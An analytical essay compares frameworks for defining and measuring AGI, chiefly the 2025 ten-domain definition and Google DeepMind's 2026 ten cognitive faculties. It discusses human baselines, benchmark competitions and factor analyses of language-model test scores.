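This reply defends the individual tests but somewhat weakens the case for the list of domains. Psychologists grouped narrow abilities into broad ones because human test-takers' scores on them correlated. Researchers have begun applying factor analysis to AI models to study whether machines' scores correlate differently. If they do, the ten domains may not be natural divisions of a machine's abilities, though they would still be a reasonable inventory of what people can do.

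### Which adult?

In *A Definition of AGI*, a score of 100 stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, a higher standard than the degree that "well-educated" suggests. That person would need top marks in exams across several subjects, a result in the top tenth on Raven's matrices, competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus. They would also have to sketch well, keep a beat and remember a list of words for two days.

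Few people, if any, could pass every test on the list. The paper gives no total score for any person, and Google DeepMind later objected to how earlier frameworks handled coverage and comparison with people. A deaf professor would lose the points for speech recognition, rhythm, musical judgement and auditory working memory, but would be no less generally intelligent. If general intelligence requires a score of 100, most of the people whose abilities inspired the list are not generally intelligent. The list is easier to defend as a sufficient condition, since a system that passed every test would have an exceptionally wide range of abilities.

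### What the list leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues excluded movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than "its actuators or sensors". This departs from CHC theory, which includes abilities for movement, touch and smell. The exclusion rightly avoids requiring a sense of smell, but it is applied inconsistently. A system earns points for moving a mouse quickly and speaking in a natural voice, although both depend on its output equipment at least as much as on its thinking.

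Social ability has no domain either. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that it is spread across the other domains, with empathy under common sense, reading faces under visual processing, and understanding what other people believe under reasoning.

A harder objection is that the list misses whatever makes current models seem shallow. Suppose a programmer asks a model to reorganise some code. The model does so competently, but when the programmer asks whether the change was a good idea, it replies that the code is now worse. A good colleague would have mentioned this beforehand. The model had the necessary knowledge, reasoning and writing ability, but it did not apply its judgement until somebody asked, and none of the ten domains tests for that.

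The paper attributes the gap between models' exam results and their usefulness mainly to their inability to store new memories, which means they have to relearn the context in every session. This explains why a model repeats last week's mistake, but not the programmer's case, which takes place within a single conversation. Factor analysis may be part of the reason the paper leaves out the ability to speak up when a request seems foolish. If nearly all adults do this, there would be little reason to include it in tests of individual differences.

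Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. A model may reread a very long conversation because it has no lasting memory, or search the internet because its recall is unreliable. They consider these workarounds inefficient and inadequate for tasks that last weeks, so they switch off external tools in the memory tests.

The line between a workaround and an ability is unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues allowed GPT-5 to write out its reasoning before answering the test questions, which also uses a strength in language to support a weaker faculty. An agent's saved notes are similarly hard to classify. An agent of 2026 may still score zero for storage if its notes count as an external tool, but it could earn some of the ten points, with no change to its underlying model, if they count as part of the system, as they would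 under Laird and Wray's requirements.

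## Google DeepMind's ten cognitive faculties, 2026

Five months after *A Definition of AGI* appeared, Ryan Burnell and twelve colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which also based its list on research into the human mind. They objected that existing efforts, including the 2025 definition, did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. Burnell's coauthors included Shane Legg, whose 2007 definition had relied on a single principle instead of a list.

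The 2025 domains came from factor analysis, which can only find abilities in which people differ. Burnell and colleagues also drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients, which can distinguish between abilities that nearly everyone has. Some patients with amnesia, for example, can learn and keep a new skill but cannot retain new facts. This suggests the two kinds of learning are distinct, even if healthy people vary little in either. The 2026 list has separate faculties for attention, metacognition and social cognition, none of which had its own domain in 2025. But Burnell and colleagues give no procedure for deciding where one faculty ends and the next begins, and they don't explain why there should be ten.

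| Faculty | Definition | Some of the abilities it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Extract and process sensory information | Recognising objects, following speech, understanding text |
| Generation | Produce speech, text, movements and computer actions | Writing, speaking, using tools, forming internal thoughts |
| Attention | Focus cognitive resources on particular stimuli, thoughts or demands | Ignoring distractions, noticing sudden changes |
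| Learning | Acquire knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction | Forming concepts, learning by watching or by practice |
| Memory | Store and retrieve information over time | Facts, events, remembering to do something later, forgetting |
| Reasoning | Draw valid conclusions by applying logical principles | Deduction, induction, analogy, arithmetic |
| Metacognition | Know, monitor and control one's own cognitive processes | Judging one's own confidence, correcting errors |
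| Executive functions | Direct behaviour towards goals | Planning, suppressing habits, switching tasks |
| Problem solving (composite) | Find effective solutions to problems in particular domains | Programming, everyday physics, scientific discovery |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpret social information and respond to it appropriately | Understanding other minds, cooperation, negotiation |

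The list contains only competencies, so a machine does not need separate short-term and long-term memories, for instance, if it can keep track of information another way. It does not need every human sense either. Burnell and colleagues cover sight and hearing in detail but leave touch and smell for later, because their importance for intelligence is unclear. They add text perception, which people lack because they have to see or feel a text to read it. A language model receives text directly as numerical codes. An AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person reading it on a page.

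### Metacognition in detail

An appendix divides the faculties into abilities and many of these into sub-abilities. Metacognition has ten sub-abilities in three groups, which the work of a translator can illustrate:

- *Metacognitive knowledge* covers what the translator knows about her own limits, ways of learning, memory and habits. She knows that she is weak on legal terms and that her sentences tend to run long.
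- *Metacognitive monitoring* covers confidence, progress in learning, errors and sources. She can tell how likely a rendering is to be right, whether she has mastered the client's vocabulary, when she has skipped a clause, and whether a term came from the client's glossary or from her own guess.
- *Metacognitive control* means acting on this information. She corrects the skipped clause, and she stops revising words she already knows so that she can study the others.

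Confidence is the easiest of these to measure. If a model says it is 80 per cent sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 should be correct. However, a model might learn to report suitable percentages without using them in its decisions. A winner of a competition to build tests for the framework raised this problem in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* and suggested making the model bet. Suppose it wins one point for a right answer, loses three for a wrong one and gets nothing if it declines to answer. If p is its chance of being right, answering is worth

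p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. A model that wants points and says it is 60 per cent sure should decline. If it answers anyway, its stated confidence is not guiding its actions.

### Basic and composite faculties

Burnell and colleagues call the first eight faculties the basic building blocks of cognition. They call the last two, problem solving and social cognition, composite because each requires a system to use several of the others together. For example, to fix a leaking tap, a person has to see where the water comes from, remember where the valve is, work out which part has failed, plan the repair and carry it out.

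Tests of composite faculties partly address the old worry about bundles of special-purpose programs, because a bundle whose programs could not share results would fail at a task such as repairing a tap.

The line between basic and composite faculties is less clear than it looks in the table. Working memory, the ability to manipulate information in one's head, is listed under executive functions, which are classed as basic. But according to the appendix, it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning, which is what makes a faculty composite. The appendix also notes that psychologists often count selective attention, and sometimes metacognitive control, as an executive function. Mathematics appears twice, with algebra under reasoning and the use of mathematical techniques under problem solving.

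The difference is therefore a matter of degree. Overlap does less harm here than in the workshop's 2012 list because nobody adds the ten scores together, so an ability that appears twice does not count twice. But a system that plans badly will probably score low on both executive functions and problem solving, and a reader could mistake one weakness for two.

### From tasks to a profile

The paper proposes to evaluate a system in three stages.

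1. *Testing.* The system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty and vary in format and difficulty. They should also be held out, meaning that the questions stay private so that no system can train on them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. *A human baseline.* A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly an American high-school diploma.
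3. *A cognitive profile.* For each faculty, researchers calculate what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms.

The education requirement exists because many real tasks depend on knowledge that people acquire at school or as adults. It sets a more realistic standard than the 2025 list, on which hardly anyone could get a perfect score. However, the paper does not specify which countries the sample should represent.

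The same task does not always make sense for both people and machines. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people on metacognition and three kinds of awareness. One question checks whether a model knows it has no physical appearance to rely on, by asking whether the test-taker would do better to persuade someone with thoughtful replies or with charm, wit and beauty. The researchers dropped the group of questions that includes this one from the human test because it could not be transferred to people. Google DeepMind's list also includes knowledge of one's own limitations, and some of a machine's limitations have no human counterpart.

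A profile also needs one score per faculty, and Burnell and colleagues leave open how to calculate it. The simplest method is to average the task results, but strength in one ability can then hide weakness in another. A system that always noticed its errors but never corrected them could still get a respectable average for metacognition. Burnell and colleagues suggest item-response theory as a more sophisticated alternative. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker, but it could still hide such a weakness if it produced only one number for the faculty.

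Hendrycks and colleagues switched off external tools for their memory tests. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and because people will use the system with its tools. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A history test, for example, does not measure what a system remembers if the system can search the internet. They would decide such cases test by test, and would at least give the human participants the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but the history test would still measure the ability to search instead of memory.

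### What a profile would show

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes the profiles of three imaginary systems. The first falls below the human median in at least one faculty. According to the paper, this is a significant cognitive weakness likely to cause trouble in some real situations. The second is above the median in all ten faculties, so it can match at least half of the people sampled and should do well in many real situations. The third reaches the 99th percentile in all ten and can match almost anyone in the sample.

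Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would do so. People's abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would. The other ten would have what the paper calls a significant weakness, although most of them presumably hold down jobs and run households. The median is therefore too high a threshold for detecting a weakness that matters.

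The phrase "at least 50%" can also be misread. A system just above the median on every faculty beats half of the sample on each one, but not the same half each time. Under the same assumptions, it would beat only one person in eleven on all ten faculties at once.

Burnell and colleagues do not call any of the three profiles AGI. Even for the 99th-percentile profile, they want further scrutiny before anyone draws a conclusion, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability. In a sample of 1,000 people, the 99th percentile depends on the best ten, who are unlikely to include a leading mathematician or a gifted diplomat. The researchers considered a somewhat stricter requirement, that the system match the best score in the sample, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

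### Speed, propensities and creativity

The 2025 definition gave speed a tenth of the points. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list of faculties because it isn't purely cognitive and depends partly on hardware and network connections. The same reasoning would exclude perception and memory, which are on the list, since hardware also limits how well a system sees and how much it can store. A better reason is that speed describes how a system does everything else, and Burnell and colleagues do recommend measuring it across all the faculties.

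However, the three profiles do not include those measurements. The paper's example is a self-driving car, which has to identify a hazard quickly as well as correctly. A system could score above the median in all ten faculties on tests without a time limit and still be unable to drive.

Propensities are what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. They include its willingness to take risks and how well its behaviour fits human values. Burnell and colleagues consider them critical for safety but beyond the scope of a paper about capabilities. The paper lists deception and persuasion as social skills, with a note that they may be harmful. A system that could deceive people but never did, for example, would have the ability without the propensity.

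Tests can't cleanly separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, because a tester sees only what it does. A system that refuses to deceive anyone may get the same score as one that doesn't know how. *Designing Games for LLMs* raises a similar doubt about whether models are making their best effort, and suggests testing each model with a range of prompts. The distinction is also unclear when the ability being tested is doing something unprompted. If a model carries out a foolish request and criticises it only when asked, it may have failed to notice the problem, which would be a weakness in metacognition, or it may have noticed but not been inclined to mention it.

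Creativity is left off the list for other reasons. Psychologists disagree about how to define it, and a common definition requires creative work to be novel and of high quality. Burnell and colleagues point out that quality is subjective and varies between domains, and that novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They think testers can instead measure the abilities that contribute to creativity, such as mental flexibility, knowledge and problem solving.

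Subjectivity is a good reason to leave out poetry, but not to leave out all creative work. A mathematical proof can be new, and a computer can check whether it is correct. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress that AI helped make on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The list does include scientific creativity as "knowledge discovery", the part of problem solving that covers the ability to produce new hypotheses, experiments and solutions.

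The paper includes composite faculties because a system may have several abilities but be unable to combine them. Measuring the abilities that contribute to creativity separately also conflicts with this reasoning, under which creativity could have been a third composite faculty.

### The weakness hypothesis

Besides hypothesising that the ten faculties capture the key capabilities of a highly general and capable system, Burnell and colleagues make a claim about what happens when one of them is deficient:

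*If a system has a significant weakness in one or more of the ten faculties, there are probably real-world tasks that it cannot do and most people can.*

This makes each faculty close to necessary for doing everything most people can do. Unless the list is complete, a system without weaknesses in any of the faculties might still be unable to do some things people can.

The claim is empirical, and the paper acknowledges that researchers still need to test it. They would have to measure the faculties first and performance on real tasks separately. Otherwise, whenever a system failed at a job, someone could conclude that one of its faculties must have been weak, and no result could count against the hypothesis. They would also need a stricter definition of "significant" than falling below the median, since most people who score below it can do what most people do.

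Even then, the word "some" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A critic would have to show that a system with a clear weakness can still do every task most people can, and nobody can test every task. The paper's examples suggest a more testable version. A system that cannot plan should struggle with long, multi-step tasks, and one with poor social understanding should struggle in complicated dealings with people. If two systems differed mainly in planning, the weaker planner should fall further behind as tasks get longer. If the gap did not grow, planning would matter less than the list implies.

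### Building the missing tests

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* identified useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but large gaps in the benchmarks for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Google announced the paper together with a competition on Kaggle, its platform for data science contests. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design tests for those four faculties or for executive functions. The prizes came to $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each of the five categories and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

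A competition can gather many ideas quickly, but it is hard to reconcile with the requirement for private questions. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker from Google's Kaggle team described open-source results as part of the intended outcome. Developers can train on published questions, so a winning test would need new ones before it could be used in the protocol.

Turn Bench, a set of simple games, was one of the winners in the executive functions category. In its farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five days building a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake" but kept building. In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures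 are strong against which. The model Qwen3-30B found the best match on its third turn but then spent about ten turns rechecking the alternatives, and the rules had reversed by the time it committed to a choice.

*Designing Games for LLMs* attributes such failures to poor working memory and flexibility, among other things. Haiku's mistake fits poor metacognition just as well, since the model noticed its error but did not correct it. Even a game with only a few decisions does not isolate one faculty. The human comparison was also far from the planned baseline, because the designers had five people try the games and all five found them trivial. The post expresses doubt that Turn Bench scores carry over to practical work, because psychologists have decades of evidence linking human test results to professional success and little such evidence exists for language models.

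Other tests cover only part of a faculty. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) has 452 questions across the competition's five faculties, plus an extra task that its developers created during the competition. Its 88 questions on executive functions test flexibility, self-restraint and switching between tasks, but not planning. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the metacognition category, tested seven models on 100 questions each, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58.

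The judging drew criticism after the results came out on 1 June. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion article on nocode.tech, reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and that users of the forum Hacker News dismissed another winning entry as obviously machine-written. The article does not examine that entry's questions, and a machine-written test can still be good, so the complaint is better evidence about the entry's prose than about its value as a benchmark.

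### No profile of a real system yet

As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind does not seem to have published a ten-faculty profile of any real system. Such a profile would have been useful in September, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived. AGI Society responded that there was no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and that nobody had directly evaluated OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on some of the proposed dimensions.

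Other researchers have used the list mainly as a vocabulary. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes a controller that developers can add to a language-model agent, and states which of the ten faculties the controller affects. It reports measurements for two faculties and behavioural evidence for a third. The paper compares agents with and without the controller, and says this design cannot produce a profile of the whole agent.

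Li and colleagues came closer to the planned comparison with people, although they used a different list. They gave 153 questions to 12 engineers, 12 doctoral students and 12 high-school students. The engineers averaged 66.7 out of 100, the doctoral students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. The best of 18 language models scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9. Most models fell well short of people in metacognition and self-awareness. Thirty-six people from three groups are not a representative sample, and the models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier. The results still support reporting separate scores, because the best model's narrow lead in the total would have hidden most models' gap in metacognition.

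Burnell and Oran Kelly, another author of the framework, also worked on *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt. When the models had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers. The designers chose the questions partly for how surprising a failure would be, so they are not a fair sample of perception. But the results show that a profile based on one attempt per question could make a system look more dependable than it is.

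## Where the lists agree and whether their items are arbitrary

The seven lists range in length from Voss's eight items in 2002 to the nineteen that Bieger and Thórisson drew from air traffic control. Similar items often have different names. The table compares the lists on ten abilities. "Yes" means the list names the ability, and "part" means it covers only some aspect of it. Newell's column uses the 1990 version of his list. Laird and Wray's column covers their twelve requirements but not the characteristics of the world from which they derived them.

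| Ability | Newell, 1990 | Voss, 2002 | Laird and Wray, 2010 | Workshop, 2012 | Air traffic control, 2018 | Human testing, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Action | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Yes |
| Memory | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes |
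| Reasoning | Part | No | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planning | No | No | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Social understanding | Part | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-monitoring | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Motivation or emotion | Part | Part | No | Yes | No | Part | Part |

Perception, action, memory and learning appear on every list in some form. Self-monitoring is missing only from the 2025 list, whose closest equivalent is the four points for avoiding hallucinations. Planning, language and social understanding are each on four lists. Only the 2012 workshop listed emotion as a separate ability, though several other lists include goals or empathy.

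A "no" in the table does not always mean that the authors thought an AGI could do without the ability. Voss expected language and reasoning to develop from simpler abilities, and Laird expected an agent to get language from knowledge. Bieger and Thórisson's omission of language from their requirements for air traffic control is odder, because controllers spend much of their day giving pilots instructions.

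All the lists include perception, action, memory and learning, but these four abilities describe almost any machine that learns. A modern thermostat senses the temperature, stores the times at which people turn it up, learns to heat the house before then, and switches the boiler on and off, but nobody would call it an AGI. To exclude it, a list has to specify how broad the abilities must be, and the authors agree much less about that. Voss wanted a system that could in principle learn anything. The workshop's quantitative area stops at simple measurement, while the 2025 list includes calculus.

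### Lists with the same ancestors

The seven groups did not work independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the items reflect something real. Laird worked with Newell on Soar in the 1980s and helped write the 1989 version of Newell's criteria. The Knoxville workshop adopted the requirements that Laird published with Wray, and Bieger and Thórisson cited them. Goertzel co-edited the book that contained Voss's essay and then helped organise the workshop. Shane Legg co-wrote part of Voss's essay and, 24 years later, co-wrote Google DeepMind's paper.

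The 2025 list has fewer ties to this family, but like nearly all the others, it draws on human psychology. According to Wang, the idea of AGI was itself inspired by *g*, the psychologists' general factor.

Even if the lists were completely independent, their agreement would not show that the items are required for general intelligence, because all the authors had the same example, human intelligence. Biologists who had seen only birds might all list feathers as a requirement for flight, and they would be wrong, since bats and insects fly without them.

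Counting the abilities that engineers have built does not settle whether the lists' items are arbitrary. Kotseruba and Tsotsos surveyed 84 cognitive architectures and concentrated on core abilities such as perception, attention, action selection, memory, learning and reasoning. Most of these six are also on most of the lists. But their chart of what the architectures had demonstrated used the workshop's areas. The chart can show which of those areas engineers have worked on most, but it has no category for an ability that the workshop missed, so it cannot show that the areas are the right ones.

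A similar problem affects an earlier claim that AGI designs were converging. Waser (2008), in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, noted that the developers of four systems, including NARS, had compared their designs using the structure of one of them, LIDA. He took LIDA to be the consensus architecture of the mind. But describing any four designs in the terms of one of them will make them look more alike.

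### Five ways to justify an item

Since agreement settles so little, each item needs its own justification. The lists and rival proposals rely on five kinds: expert judgement, derivation from environments, derivation from a task, derivation from a principle, and correlations among human scores. The sense of smell is a good test of these methods, because a general intelligence could do without it and a reliable method should therefore leave it out.

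Experts used their judgement to include it in the 2012 list. Experts can notice abilities that statistical methods miss, including those that nearly everyone has. But they find it hard to exclude anything, because every human ability seems to belong to human intelligence. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, object to reproducing a process in a computer "merely because it is observed in human cognition". Some features of the human mind may be historical accidents, so they would require a feature only if there is a reason for every intelligent system to have it.

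Deriving the list from environments makes its items less arbitrary. An agent needs smell only if its world contains something important that it cannot detect in any other way. A household robot should notice a gas leak, but it could use a gas detector instead of smell. This method can therefore exclude an ability if an agent could cope with the same world without it. However, the method doesn't determine which worlds matter, and smell would be on the list for a planet where scent was the only sign of a predator.

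Bieger and Thórisson derived requirements from a task, arguing that an AGI must have whatever abilities air traffic control requires because people can do the job. By the same reasoning, an AGI must have a sense of smell, because people can judge perfumes. A defender could reply that an AGI only has to be able to learn the job once somebody gives it a suitable sensor. That seems right, but it changes the requirement from having a particular sense to being able to use a new one, which is close to Bieger and Thórisson's item on accepting varying inputs. Task analysis is good at finding such needs, and a requirement becomes more convincing if many unrelated tasks lead to it. But no single task can show that an ability is unnecessary, because the next task may require it.

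Choosing items by a principle rules out the most candidates. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, for example, an ability matters only to the extent that it helps an agent achieve its goals across many environments. Lacking a sense of smell would slightly hurt an agent in a few environments, while being unable to learn would hurt it badly in most. But someone who rejects the principle has no reason to accept the items that follow from it.

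Human test scores support including smell, which is in CHC theory but not in the 2025 list. But correlations between scores cannot show that a machine needs an ability, however clearly that ability stands out in people. They can show that two supposed abilities are really one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If they correlate no more closely with each other than with a quiz on history or geography, they provide no evidence of a separate mathematical ability, only of a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

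Other items reflect what a list's author wants an AGI for. Waser proposed adding the "desire to live and work together in an inclusive community" to the definition of intelligence because he thought a machine with this desire would pose no existential risk to people. That may be a good reason to build sociable machines, but it doesn't show that an unsociable one would lack intelligence. The same objection applies to Bieger and Thórisson's demand that people be able to read what a system has learned.

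### Do machines' abilities divide up as people's do?

The case for using human test scores would be stronger if the abilities of AI models divided in the same way. Researchers can check this by applying factor analysis to the models' test scores.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public benchmark. Ryan Burnell labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to test. The analysis produced three factors, which he and his colleagues interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word in a text). Together, the three factors explained 82 per cent of the variation in scores. Three years later, Google DeepMind published its own list, with Burnell as first author.

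Some tasks fell into unexpected groups. A test of social bias and a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions were both grouped with reasoning. Two tests of deduction were grouped with comprehension when the researchers repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method, which works better with small samples. This may be because the reasoning factor mainly reflects complex induction, or because the tasks that count as reasoning for people do not form a single group for language models.

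The sample was very small for this kind of analysis, and the three factors fitted the data badly, scoring 0.70 on one standard index where social scientists usually expect at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues also cautioned that the results of any factor analysis depend on which tasks it includes. HELM had no tests of writing poetry or novels, for example, so the analysis could not have found a separate ability for them.

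David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tested the human categories directly in 2024. According to Kearns, they began with 3,862 models on a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They then assigned the leaderboard's tests to abilities from CHC theory, including fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, and checked whether the correlations followed those divisions. Their test was stricter than that of Burnell and colleagues because they specified the factors in advance instead of deriving them from the data.

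The human divisions did not fit, and Ilić and Gignac got an acceptable fit only with two factors. One combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. The other, which they called "artificial general ability" by analogy with *g*, influenced every test and accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation.

Other researchers have also found one dominant dimension. Kearns reports that Ruan and colleagues (2024) applied principal component analysis, a related method, to 77 models and seven benchmarks, and that a single component explained about 80 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes a factor analysis of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor was enough, and it explained 75 per cent of the variation.

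These results are evidence against using CHC's divisions for machines, at least for the text-based abilities that the benchmarks cover. They might also support giving a machine only one score, as Canivez and Youngstrom argued for people, although a dominant factor can have causes other than general intelligence.

### What a general factor among models might be

If a psychologist gave the same tests to toddlers and adults, the adults would do better on nearly everything. All the tests would therefore correlate strongly, and a large general factor would appear that mostly reflected age.

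Size could play the same role among language models. The largest model in the 2023 sample had about 1,300 times as many adjustable weights as the smallest, and bigger models tend to do better on most tests. If scores on a reading test and an arithmetic test each correlated with model size at 0.8, and the tests had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Among models of the same size, the correlation would be zero. The observed average correlation between tests was 0.56 in the 2023 study and 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's.

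Kearns argues that this has largely happened and that the factors in earlier studies often stand in for size. He therefore built size into his analysis, so that a model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities, along with some measurement error, determine its scores. When he fitted this to a large set of results from the leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac had used, the dominant factor disappeared and the remaining abilities were easier to interpret. His version also predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that derives abilities from scores without allowing for error.

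Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the number of weights explained only 25 per cent of the variation in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data. The rest could reflect a real general ability, other advantages that help a model on most tests, such as more or better training data, or both.

The tests may also be too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its single factor as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Burnell and colleagues had made a similar point about HELM, whose designers meant it to cover a variety of abilities. Both conclude that researchers need tests of more distinct abilities. So nobody yet knows how much of the general factor comes from the models and how much from the choice of benchmarks.

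It is also unclear what population these models represent. When psychologists test 1,000 adults, they hope to learn about adults in general. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests and that the set of available models changes quickly. A structure found among the models of 2023 might not hold for those of 2026.

Finally, factor analysis misses an ability that every model lacks, just as it misses one that every person has. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so storage would form no factor in a sample of models like them, even though it was GPT-5's most serious weakness. The results on general ability are therefore a poor argument for replacing a profile with a single score.

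### Why a factor need not be part of a mind

A factor could appear in every study without corresponding to anything inside a single person or machine. Factor analysis describes how individuals differ from one another, whereas a list of required abilities is usually meant to describe what one mind must contain.

Expensive cars, for example, tend to accelerate faster, brake better and have quieter cabins than cheap ones. An analyst who had only the test results would find a general factor of car quality, even though no part of a car corresponds to it. The measurements are correlated because manufacturers spend more on every part of an expensive car.

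A correlation across people can even be the reverse of the correlation within one person. Skilled typists are usually both faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy go together across a group. But when any one typist speeds up, they make mistakes more often. A researcher who studied only the group might wrongly conclude that typing faster improves accuracy.

In their 2023 study, for example, Burnell and colleagues looked at instruction tuning, in which developers further train a language model to follow instructions and answer questions. Tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). The researchers thought this made sense because tuning moves a model away from predicting ordinary text and towards giving users the answers they want. The two factors therefore at least partly reflect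 differences in how developers trained the models, and they do not show that any model has separate components for reasoning and language modelling.

Researchers have to intervene in a single system to find its parts. They could disable some of a network's connections and see which abilities fail, much as psychologists learn from patients with brain damage. If one change destroyed a model's planning but left its arithmetic intact, and another did the reverse, researchers would have good reason to treat planning and arithmetic as separate abilities in that model. Burnell and colleagues suggested disabling parts of models in this way and testing each version, but their purpose was to get more data for factor analysis.

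None of this matters much if a list only describes what a system should be able to do, because a tester can check reading and arithmetic separately whether or not the system has a separate part for each. It matters more for the total score in the 2025 definition, which depends on where the boundaries between domains fall. If those boundaries describe only how people differ, using them for machines is convenient but doesn't show how machines' abilities are divided.

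### Wang's single principle

Pei Wang objects to defining intelligence by any set of functions. His introduction to the field sorts AGI projects by what they try to reproduce from human intelligence: the structure of the brain, human behaviour, the capability to solve particular problems, a collection of cognitive functions, or a general principle. Most of the seven lists fall mainly under functions. Waser quotes Wang as saying in 2008 that all five kinds of definition are valid and fruitful but set different goals and require different methods. Wang's objection to functions is practical, because researchers have developed techniques for each function separately, and the results are so fragmented and rigid that it is hard to make them work together.

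Wang and colleagues illustrate this with research on learning. Separate groups study learning while acting, learning from a single example, transferring knowledge to new tasks, and learning throughout life. According to Wang and colleagues, most of these groups still treat learning as a procedure that runs the same way whatever the system has experienced. Wang and colleagues argue that a system whose learning depended on its history and current situation would have all these features as aspects of one process, and that treating the features separately makes AGI harder to achieve.

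Thórisson helped write both that paper and the air traffic control list, which has separate items for several of these features. The two positions are compatible if the list describes only what to check. A doctor can measure temperature and pulse separately without assuming that a fever and a racing heart have different causes. The problem arises when an engineer treats the items as separate parts to build.

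Wang's alternative is to define intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By insufficient, he means that the system has limited computing power, has to respond in real time and may face situations that nothing in its experience has prepared it for. Several familiar items follow from this:

- A system with limited storage has to forget.
- A system that may run out of time needs to be able to act on the best answer it has found so far.
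- A system that can meet anything new must be ready to revise whatever it believes.

Wang designed NARS around this principle, and he regards its learning, reasoning and planning as aspects of the same process. His conditions closely resemble the limited computation, changing environment and novel tasks from which Laird and Wray derived many of their requirements. He makes these conditions part of the definition, whereas Laird and Wray treated them as facts about the world an agent works in.

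Deriving a list from a principle protects against one kind of arbitrariness, because nobody can add a sense of smell or a knack for music without showing that it follows from the principle. But someone still has to choose the principle. A computer with unlimited time and memory that found the best action by working through every possible plan would be extremely intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition, but not intelligent at all by Wang's, because it would never have to work with too little time or memory. Both definitions have respectable arguments behind them, and the choice between them affects which systems count as intelligent.

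The usual reply to Wang is that a principle is hard to test without a list. Suppose two laboratories each say that their system adapts well with insufficient knowledge and resources. A tester has to decide what the systems should adapt to, how little time and information they should have, and how much improvement is enough, since even a thermostat adapts. If the tester uses only puzzles, a system that cannot cope with people will pass, so the tester will also want social tasks, tasks that take weeks, and tasks that involve physical objects. These tasks form a list, and although its items may be kinds of situation instead of abilities, they raise the same doubts about what belongs on it.

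Wang concedes part of this in his survey. He writes that definitions like his have been criticised as vague, that intelligence may have too many aspects for a single theory to explain and reproduce, and that there is no agreed way to measure it. But he makes a fair complaint about tests based on lists, which is that researchers who say an AGI system has a certain capability have often demonstrated only one instance of it. For example, a robot that plans a route to the kitchen may not be able to plan in general.

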